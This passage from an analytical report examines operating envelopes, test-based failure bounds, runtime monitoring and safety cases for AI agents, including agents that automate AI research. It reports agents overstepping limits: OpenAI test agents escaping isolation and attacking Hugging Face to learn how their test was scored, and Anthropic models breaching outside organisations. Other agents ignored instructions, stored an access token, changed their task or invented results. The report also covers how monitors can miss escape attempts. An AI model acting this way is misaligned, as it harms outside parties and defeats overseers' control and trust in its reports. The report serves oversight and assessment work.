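The guardrails work equally well after the storm because they do not depend on what customers ask, but the remaining failures do depend on it. Code can verify that a customer owns a booking and that the fare allows cancellation, but not that the model has interpreted the request correctly. The airline could require customers to confirm each cancellation, which would help those who read the message carefully.

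The airline also cannot control what customers believe. If the agent wrongly promises a refund, the refund tool will block the payment, but the customer may already have bought another ticket. A passenger may also ask whether it is safe to fly after surgery and trust the answer. The airline can tell the agent not to give medical advice and filter its replies, but it is then relying on neural guardrails again. For these failures, the airline still needs an operational profile and an oracle, as it would without an envelope.

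### An envelope with a certificate

Luong Tuan and Sanyal (2026), in *Toward Pre-Deployment Assurance for Enterprise AI Agents*, define an agent's envelope formally. It has five parts, which they illustrate with an agent that looks for money laundering:

| Part | Example |
|---|---|
| Permitted actions | Flag a transaction, file a report or escalate a case, but not approve a loan |
| Subjects it may reason about | Money laundering, identity checks, sanctions |
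| Conditions that must always hold | Never tell a customer about a report of suspicious activity |
| Regulations | US financial rules |
| Autonomy, from 0 to 3 | Level 2: acts within its limits and escalates when unsure |

A run complies only if every step stays within all the limits, which is harder to achieve in long tasks. If each step independently has a 99.9% chance of complying, a 100-step task has only about a 90% chance of complying throughout. Some limits are also easier to check than others. Code can compare an action with a list, but deciding which subjects an agent is reasoning about requires interpretation.

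The agent then takes a set of tests, and the results go into a signed "trust certificate". The system approves agents that pass at least 95% of the tests, requires a manual review for those that pass between 80% and 95%, and blocks the rest. The certificate expires after a set time and becomes invalid if anyone changes the agent's code, the model or the description of the industry's rules. A company that adopts a new model every three months would therefore need at least four certificates a year.

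Luong Tuan and Sanyal tested only part of this design. They had a language model use four methods to write 1,800 test scenarios for finance, banking, insurance and healthcare in the United States and Vietnam. Scenarios based on a structured description of each industry's rules covered 48.3% of 125 legal requirements, while the certificate requires 95%. Scenarios based on invented customers covered 33.1%, and the difference between these two methods was statistically significant. The other two methods were simpler and covered 41% and 45%, which was not significantly worse than the structured method.

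The structured method was no better at catching faults. Its tests detected 40% of the 25 planted, compared with 48% to 57% for the other methods. No agent in the pilot met the 95% pass mark. The software to run the tests and block agents that fail them exists only as a proposal. A language model judged the results, and Luong Tuan founded the company that develops the platform. The study is therefore some evidence for one way of writing tests, but not for the certificate.

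A 95% pass rate would not show that an agent fails on fewer than 5% of demands, because the test scenarios are based on the rulebook rather than on actual use. Even if they were sampled at random from the operational profile, the pilot's sets of 30 would be too small to show this. An agent that passed 29 of 30 scenarios would be approved, although its PFD could be as high as 15% at 95% confidence.

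The paper also describes an error that no list of permitted actions would have prevented, because an agent made it while screening customers, its assigned task. A Vietnamese bank ran the agent alongside its normal process, and the agent missed two matches with a United Nations sanctions list. The software had dropped the accents from Vietnamese names.

Bensalem, Dong and colleagues (2026) argue in *A Three-Layer Probabilistic Assume-Guarantee Architecture Is Structurally Required* that no single check can cover everything, because the necessary information arrives at different times. Their example is a care robot told to visit three rooms. One layer checks the plan against the instructions and rules before the robot observes anything. A second layer compares the current surroundings with the ODD, finds that one room is closed for a medical procedure and removes it from the plan. This layer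 also sets how independently the robot may act, which tools it may use and how long it may continue before the next check. A third layer monitors the robot's movements.

If each of the three layers fails to give its guarantee in at most 1% of cases, the whole system fails to give its guarantee in at most 3%, whether or not the failures are independent. But the architecture is only a sketch, and Bensalem and colleagues do not yet know how to estimate the three failure probabilities reliably from an agent's records, in which successive observations depend on one another.

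### Intended purpose in European law

The European Union's AI Act also ties the assessment of many systems to their use. A system's intended purpose is the use that its provider describes in the instructions, sales material and technical documents, including the context and conditions of use. For high-risk systems, such as those that screen job applicants, providers will have to assess the risks of the intended purpose and of "reasonably foreseeable misuse", which is use outside that purpose that may result from predictable human behaviour or interaction with other systems. They will also have to test each system against measures and probabilistic thresholds that they set in advance to suit its purpose.

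An intended purpose resembles an ODD, but describing a use does not by itself stop anyone from using the system differently. The Act partly addresses this by shifting responsibility. A company that repurposes a support agent to screen job applicants takes on the duties of a high-risk system's provider.

A general-purpose model has no single purpose, so the Act has separate rules for it. Providers generally have to document the model for companies that build on it. Providers of the most capable models, which the Act describes as posing "systemic risk", must also evaluate them, including with adversarial tests, and reduce the risks they find. The Act presumes that a model belongs in this group if its training took more than 10²⁵ computing operations.

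A voluntary Code of Practice, published in July 2025, explains how these providers can comply. It names four risks to assess: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. Under the Code, evaluators should bring out the model's abilities at least as well as people likely to misuse it could, and give it the kinds of tools it is expected to have in use. They should also reduce the chance that the model hides its abilities during the tests.

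These evaluations are designed to find the most a model can do, so they are closer to debug testing than to acceptance testing. A good result does not show how often a particular product will fail. Emergo by UL, a consultancy for medical device makers, therefore advises manufacturers that use a general-purpose model to evaluate the risks specific to the intended use themselves, with help from clinicians and patient representatives.

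### The price of a tighter envelope

The airline could remove most of the remaining uncertainty about its agent by letting it send only replies that staff have approved. The airline would then know everything the agent might say, but the agent would offer customers little more than a menu of fixed replies.

| System | What customers can do | What the airline can enforce for every request |
|---|---|---|
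| Assistant with a command line and internet access | Ask for almost anything | Very little |
| Support agent with four tools | Ask anything, but only manage bookings | Rules on bookings and refunds |
| Menu of approved replies | Choose from a list | Rules on bookings and refunds, and the wording of every reply |

The benchmark results with symbolic guardrails suggest that restricting an agent need not make it worse at its permitted tasks. But the restriction rules out all the other tasks it could have done. An airline may lose little, since few customers need its support agent to write a program, but those other tasks are most of the product for a company that sells a general assistant or an agent for open-ended research.

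Such a company could instead define a separate envelope for each use, as Khlaaf proposes. But Anthropic found more than 3,000 kinds of task in one week of conversations with Claude. If one person spent two weeks assessing each kind, assessing them all would take more than a century, and most of the assessments would be out of date by the end.

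## Whether AI systems that do AI research have an operating envelope

AI research is open-ended work that a tight operating envelope would rule out, yet AI companies now give much of it to their own models. The companies could still limit these models by choosing their tasks, restricting their actions or controlling what happens to their results.

### How much AI research AI systems do

In September 2026 OpenAI announced that, by its own measurements, it had built an automated "research intern". OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) defines this as a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. People still set the priorities, judge the results and decide whether to scale, pause or deploy a system. By mid-August, OpenAI's research staff were running 3.1 days of agent work for every day of human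 work, up from less than one before June. But someone had to intervene at least once in more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours.

Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* describes a different measure, the R&D Automation Index. The index uses a scale by Epoch AI, a research institute, that runs from AL0 (no AI involvement) to AL5 (no person in the loop). At AL4, which Anthropic calls "leads", the AI completes most of a task from a high-level prompt while a person supervises. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* reports that the share of Anthropic's AI research at this level rose from under 1% in February 2026 to 26% in August. None of the work Anthropic measured had reached AL5. Anthropic built the index from internal records such as Slack messages and had its own models do the rating, so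 the exact share depends on the models' judgement.

METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, spent 11 weeks examining Anthropic's internal data and published the results in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). On Anthropic's index of benchmark scores, the company's models had improved 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR attributed about 80% of the acceleration to the use of AI, but considered this figure very uncertain. METR also warned that the benchmarks consist of easily verified tasks and may exaggerate the real improvement.

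### The tasks set

Some research tasks are nearly closed. An agent that tries to make a training program faster works with one program, one dataset and one score. Testers can repeat the task as often as they like, vary the starting program and use the score as the oracle.

Agents do well at such tasks. An automated search over ways to train a small language model beat the human baseline. In work by Wen and colleagues, agents working in parallel improved a method for training a strong model under the supervision of a weaker one. This is a problem in alignment, the study of how to make AI systems behave as people intend, but the agents could work on it as a closed task because the trained model's performance gave them a score. CORE-Bench tests whether a model can reproduce published results from a paper's code and data. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that success rates on it rose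 from about 20% in 2024 to near the maximum 15 months later.

Even these tasks are not completely closed, because the agent may submit any program it can write. A program could earn a high score by exploiting a flaw in the scoring. Each success also changes the next task, since the improved program becomes the new starting point.

Open-ended research has no fixed score and aims at something nobody has done. Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, tested it with what they call shadow evaluations:

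1. The authors of an unpublished paper write down its main research question without hinting at promising approaches.
2. An agent gets six days, $3,000 worth of model use, graphics processors for experiments and full access to the web.
3. The agent writes a paper, and the original authors grade it as they would a conference submission.

They ran this twice with Claude Opus 4.8. One question was about the personas that language models adopt, and the other was how to detect when the data given to a certain type of model have shifted. The agents searched the literature, repaired their computing environments and ran hundreds of experiments. But the original authors rejected both papers, giving them 2 and 1 out of 6. The agents had abandoned their most ambitious ideas after small, weak experiments. When AI reviewers criticised their drafts, the agents mostly added caveats instead of rethinking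 the work. Another run on the second question, with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, had similar problems.

The agent working on the second question also changed its own task. When its early attempts to build a detector failed, it wrote a paper arguing that no such detector could exist. A description of the original task would therefore have left out much of what the agent later did.

If these two projects were random draws from a profile of research questions, the failure of both would show, with 95% confidence, only that the PFD is above 22%. Kirgis and colleagues also acknowledge that the graders knew an AI had written the papers, and that some of the core team publicly doubt that AI will soon improve itself without limit.

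Ordinary peer review would be a weaker oracle. When the NeurIPS conference had two committees judge the same papers, the committees disagreed on about a quarter of them. About half of the accepted papers would have been rejected if the review had been repeated.

A profile of open-ended research is hard to build because its demands do not repeat. Kirgis and colleagues had to use unpublished papers so that the agents could not look up the answers. Once such a paper is published, a later model may have learned from it. Next month's questions also depend on what researchers discover this month.

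The steps of research repeat, however. OpenAI sorts its agents' work into Epoch AI's six phases: deciding what to work on, designing, building, running, analysing and communicating. In January the agents mostly wrote research and infrastructure code. By August they also did much more technical support and monitoring of training runs, but high-level planning remained a minimal part of their output. People at OpenAI thus still do most of the work that is hardest to define in advance. The company could estimate a separate PFD for each of the agents' routine jobs.

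Such estimates would provide little information about whole projects. The agents in the shadow evaluations succeeded at nearly every engineering step but misjudged when an idea deserved more work. One planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on an approach after five.

### The actions allowed

A company can list the network addresses an agent may contact, the accounts it may use, and how much money and computing time it may use. As with the airline's booking agent, limits enforced by code are much more dependable than written instructions. The GPT-5.6 agent stopped when it had spent its $3,000, but the agents running Opus 4.8 ignored instructions about how long to explore and exceeded the length limits for their papers.

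Research agents need far broader permissions than a booking agent. Those in the shadow evaluations had full control of a Linux computer, access to the open web and an email account. One agent saved an access token, which works like a password, in the project's files. The agent was allowed to write to those files, so a list of permitted actions would not have prevented it from saving the token there.

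Some agents also work on the infrastructure that enforces their limits. OpenAI's staff say that coding agents are especially good at troubleshooting internal research infrastructure. An agent that repairs network settings needs permission to change them, and that permission may let it loosen its own limits.

Limits on one model can also move work to another. On 7 August 2026, OpenAI found preliminary evidence that its model Astra might have critical hacking abilities and confined it to more secure research environments. In the following week, the computing power allocated to training Astra-class models fell by 59.2%. The allocation to other models rose by 17.2%, which made up for about 85% of the reduction. A test of those other models done before the restriction would have reflected a different mix of work.

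Companies therefore also use runtime monitors. Anthropic runs about 30,000 agents at a time on its most-used internal platform, and an automated monitor checks every action before it happens. In August the monitor examined more than a billion decisions and blocked about one in 47,000, or roughly 21,000. A second system looks for problems afterwards and flags about 100,000 transcripts a week for further automated review. About 50 of these go to people.

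The number of blocked actions does not show how many dangerous ones the monitor missed. If one decision in ten million were a serious attempt to leave the envelope, there would be 100 attempts a month, and a monitor that missed 5% would let five through. To let through fewer than one a year, it would have to miss fewer than one in 1,200, and showing this with 95% confidence would take about 3,600 realistic attempts without a miss. Testers can stage such attempts, and METR published a test of Anthropic's internal monitoring in March 2026. But staged attempts are evidence about real ones only if they resemble the attempts the next model will make.

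### Boundaries that failed in 2026

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing the hacking abilities of a large group of agents. It assumed the agents were isolated from one another and confined to the test. Instead, they broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. METR's investigation, published on 26 August, found that about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 had joined the attack.

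The attack took place from 11 to 13 July. Hugging Face, the victim, disclosed it on 16 July, but OpenAI did not trace it to its own agents until 20 July. OpenAI then shut down the service on which it trains models and restored it with much stricter limits. It also paused reinforcement learning, or training by trial and error, for two weeks on its latest models intended for release.

Anthropic had a similar failure. At the end of July it disclosed that three of its models had broken into the systems of three real organisations during misconfigured tests dating back to April, Anadolu Agency reported. Anthropic had assumed the tests would not affect anyone outside.

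These exits from an operating envelope differ from a vehicle's exit from its operational design domain (ODD). Fog reaches the park shuttle regardless of how well the shuttle drives, but an agent can cause its own exit by finding a way past a limit. A more capable model may therefore escape an environment that held its predecessor. The share *u* of demands outside the domain, in the exit-risk formula, thus depends on the model as well as on its surroundings, and an estimate of *u* from an older model may be far too low.

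The OpenAI case also shows that a closed task does not keep an agent's actions within bounds. METR concluded that the agents, which had a test to pass, attacked Hugging Face mainly to find out how the test was scored. A fixed score makes an agent's work easier to measure, but it can also give the agent a reason to look for information outside the test environment.

These incidents show that an assessor could not have treated isolation as certain. They do not give a failure rate, because nobody has published how many comparable tests the companies ran without an exit, and nobody has established that the companies found every exit.

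### The effects of the results

An agent may obey every limit while it works and still produce something that causes harm later. Merged code keeps running after the agent has stopped, often with permissions that the agent never had. A trained model can act on its own, and people may use it for tasks unrelated to the project that produced it.

The results can have a narrow envelope if people control what happens to them. The two papers in the shadow evaluations had little effect because experts read and rejected them. Likewise, a new model can stay in a separate test environment until the company finishes checking it. The agents can also catch some errors. In the shadow evaluations, subordinate agents invented or misrepresented results five times, and the main agent caught every case before the final draft.

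This control is harder to maintain when there are too many results for people to examine closely. Anthropic said that Claude wrote more than 80% of the code the company merged in May 2026. At a hypothetical company where agents merge 10,000 changes a week and one harmful defect gets past review in every 100,000 changes, a new defect enters the company's systems every ten weeks on average. If each goes unnoticed for a year, about five are present at any time. Finding them in half the time would halve that number, even if the agents were no more reliable.

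Some effects are also hard to reverse. A company can remove faulty code or stop using a model, but by then the code may have shaped several training runs and the model may have written data for its successors. Kirgis and colleagues note that OpenAI advertised GPT-5.6 Sol's help in training a smaller model but did not mention it in the smaller model's 81-page system card. Without a record of such contributions, assessors who later find a fault in one model may not know which others to check.

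A research agent's good safety record does not carry over to the models it helps to train. Each new model needs its own tests for its own uses. If it will also do research, assessors have to examine its tasks, permissions and results as well.

### What a February test says about August

Claude led less than 1% of Anthropic's AI research in February and 26% in August. Suppose assessors had run 3,000 tests in February in proportion to the work at the time, 30 of them on projects that Claude led, and seen no failures. The 95% bound on the PFD would have been about 0.001. By Bishop and Povyakalo's formula, the bound for August's mix is

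**3 × 0.26/30 = 0.026.**

The February tests therefore support a claim only 1/26 as strong in August, even if the model and the kind of project within each group have not changed.

Anthropic assessed the risks from automated research in a February report. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* says its claims cover only Claude Opus 4.6 and less capable models, which excludes the later Claude Mythos Preview. METR also thought the evidence did not adequately support Anthropic's conclusion even for the models covered. It criticised the small sample and the framing of a staff survey, and said the argument had overlooked the possibility that AI could greatly speed up research before fully automating it (METR, 2026).

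The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that Anthropic then finished training three unreleased models, one in July, one in August or September and one in September or October. Assessors who relied on a February test would have had to argue that each new model behaved like earlier models in every way that mattered.

Old test results still support some claims about a newer model. If a model could reproduce most published studies in February, its August successor probably can too. The same reasoning does not work for the absence of harmful behaviour. If the February model never left its test environment, it may have lacked the ability, which the August model may have.

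Faster progress makes test results go out of date sooner, even when the test is sound. If assessors planned to retest after each year's worth of progress at the old rate, and the rate doubled, they would have to retest every six months. Companies that use AI to speed up their research may therefore need to test more often.

### Three thousand week-long projects

To show with 95% confidence that fewer than one project in 1,000 fails, assessors need about 3,000 independent projects without a failure. If each project takes a week, running them one after another takes about 57 years. Running 1,000 at a time takes three weeks.

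A large company may be able to afford to run the projects. At the shadow evaluations' budget of $3,000 per agent, 3,000 projects would cost up to $9 million in model use, plus the cost of the experiments. Judging the projects is harder, because if an expert needs two days per project, the reviews would take 6,000 working days, or about 27 years of one person's work. The assessors would also need 3,000 suitable research questions whose answers were not yet public.

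Anthropic's ordinary work already produces far more agent activity than such a test needs, but people see only about 50 of the flagged transcripts a week. Examining 3,000 at that rate would take 60 weeks. The 50 are also the highest-priority cases, not a random sample, so they are better for finding problems than for estimating a failure rate.

If assessors divided each project into one-hour tasks to save time, they would miss failures that develop slowly. In the shadow evaluations, agents acknowledged their instructions early on but increasingly ignored them as the days passed. A test that restarted the agent every hour would probably not have revealed this.

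Running projects in parallel helps only if the results are independent. Assessors who want to certify one model can run many copies of it, just as they can test one program on many inputs. But if 3,000 copies work on only 30 different questions, the test may provide little more evidence than 30 independent projects. Shared computers, data and software can also make many projects fail at once.

Communication between agents is a more serious problem. If 1,000 agents work in parallel for three weeks and can influence one another, it is safest to count each week as one run of the whole group. The assessors then have three runs instead of 3,000, and three runs without a failure support only the claim that the PFD is below 63%, at 95% confidence. Assessors cannot assume that agents don't influence one another, because the roughly 700 agents that joined the Hugging Face attack were far from 700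 independent failures.

Even a successful test might not support a strong enough claim. If each of Anthropic's 30,000 agents completed one week-long project every week, a PFD of one in 1,000 would mean 30 failed projects a week. That may be acceptable if a failure is a poor experiment, but not if it is an attack on another company.

### A safety case before training

In September 2026 OpenAI proposed writing safety cases before frontier training runs, the runs meant to produce the most capable models. The timing makes sense because a model can behave dangerously long before its release. During reinforcement learning, it may already use tools and act in test environments. OpenAI's July incident happened during an evaluation, so a safety case written only for the release would have come too late.

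The difficulty is that the model does not exist yet. Developers can describe the training environments and test their limits, but they have to predict what the model will be able to do. The evidence for each claim therefore has a different gap:

| Claim | Evidence available before training | What remains uncertain |
|---|---|---|
| The developers know what tasks the model will get | A list of training environments and scoring programs | What the model will try in order to score well |
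| The model cannot act outside its permissions | Attempts by people and earlier models to get past the limits | Whether the new model will find another way |
| The results stay under control until someone has tested them | Restrictions on copying the model and merging its code | What the finished model can do, and whether tests will reveal it |

A safety case at this stage can support a decision to begin training under particular limits, but not a claim that the finished model will be safe. Developers would need to state in advance which findings would make them stop, check for these during training, and revise the safety case before giving the model new tools or using it for research. OpenAI says it now requires stronger evidence of aligned behaviour throughout training, and that it will slow or stop work on systems it cannot sufficiently safeguard. It also acknowledges that it does not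 yet know how to get safely all the way to AI systems that fully improve themselves.

The developers would also be judging their own system unless outsiders could check the argument. METR's November assessment is the most detailed such check so far. METR had access to test scores for unreleased models and interviewed staff, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Sam McCandlish, one of Anthropic's co-founders, defended the redactions in a post reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He argued that publishing what was driving the acceleration could show other companies how to go faster, but accepted that the redactions make METR's work harder to check.

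Outside reviewers can challenge how a company interprets its own rules. Anthropic's safety policy includes a threshold for "dramatic acceleration" of AI research. The blogger thezvi, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, quotes Ajeya Cotra of METR, who thought, based on METR's findings, that Anthropic appeared to have already crossed it. McCandlish said that Anthropic would publish its own analysis within weeks, including where it stands against the policy.

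Reviewers also have to keep up with the models. METR's assessment took 11 weeks, while Anthropic finished a new model about every six weeks between July and October.
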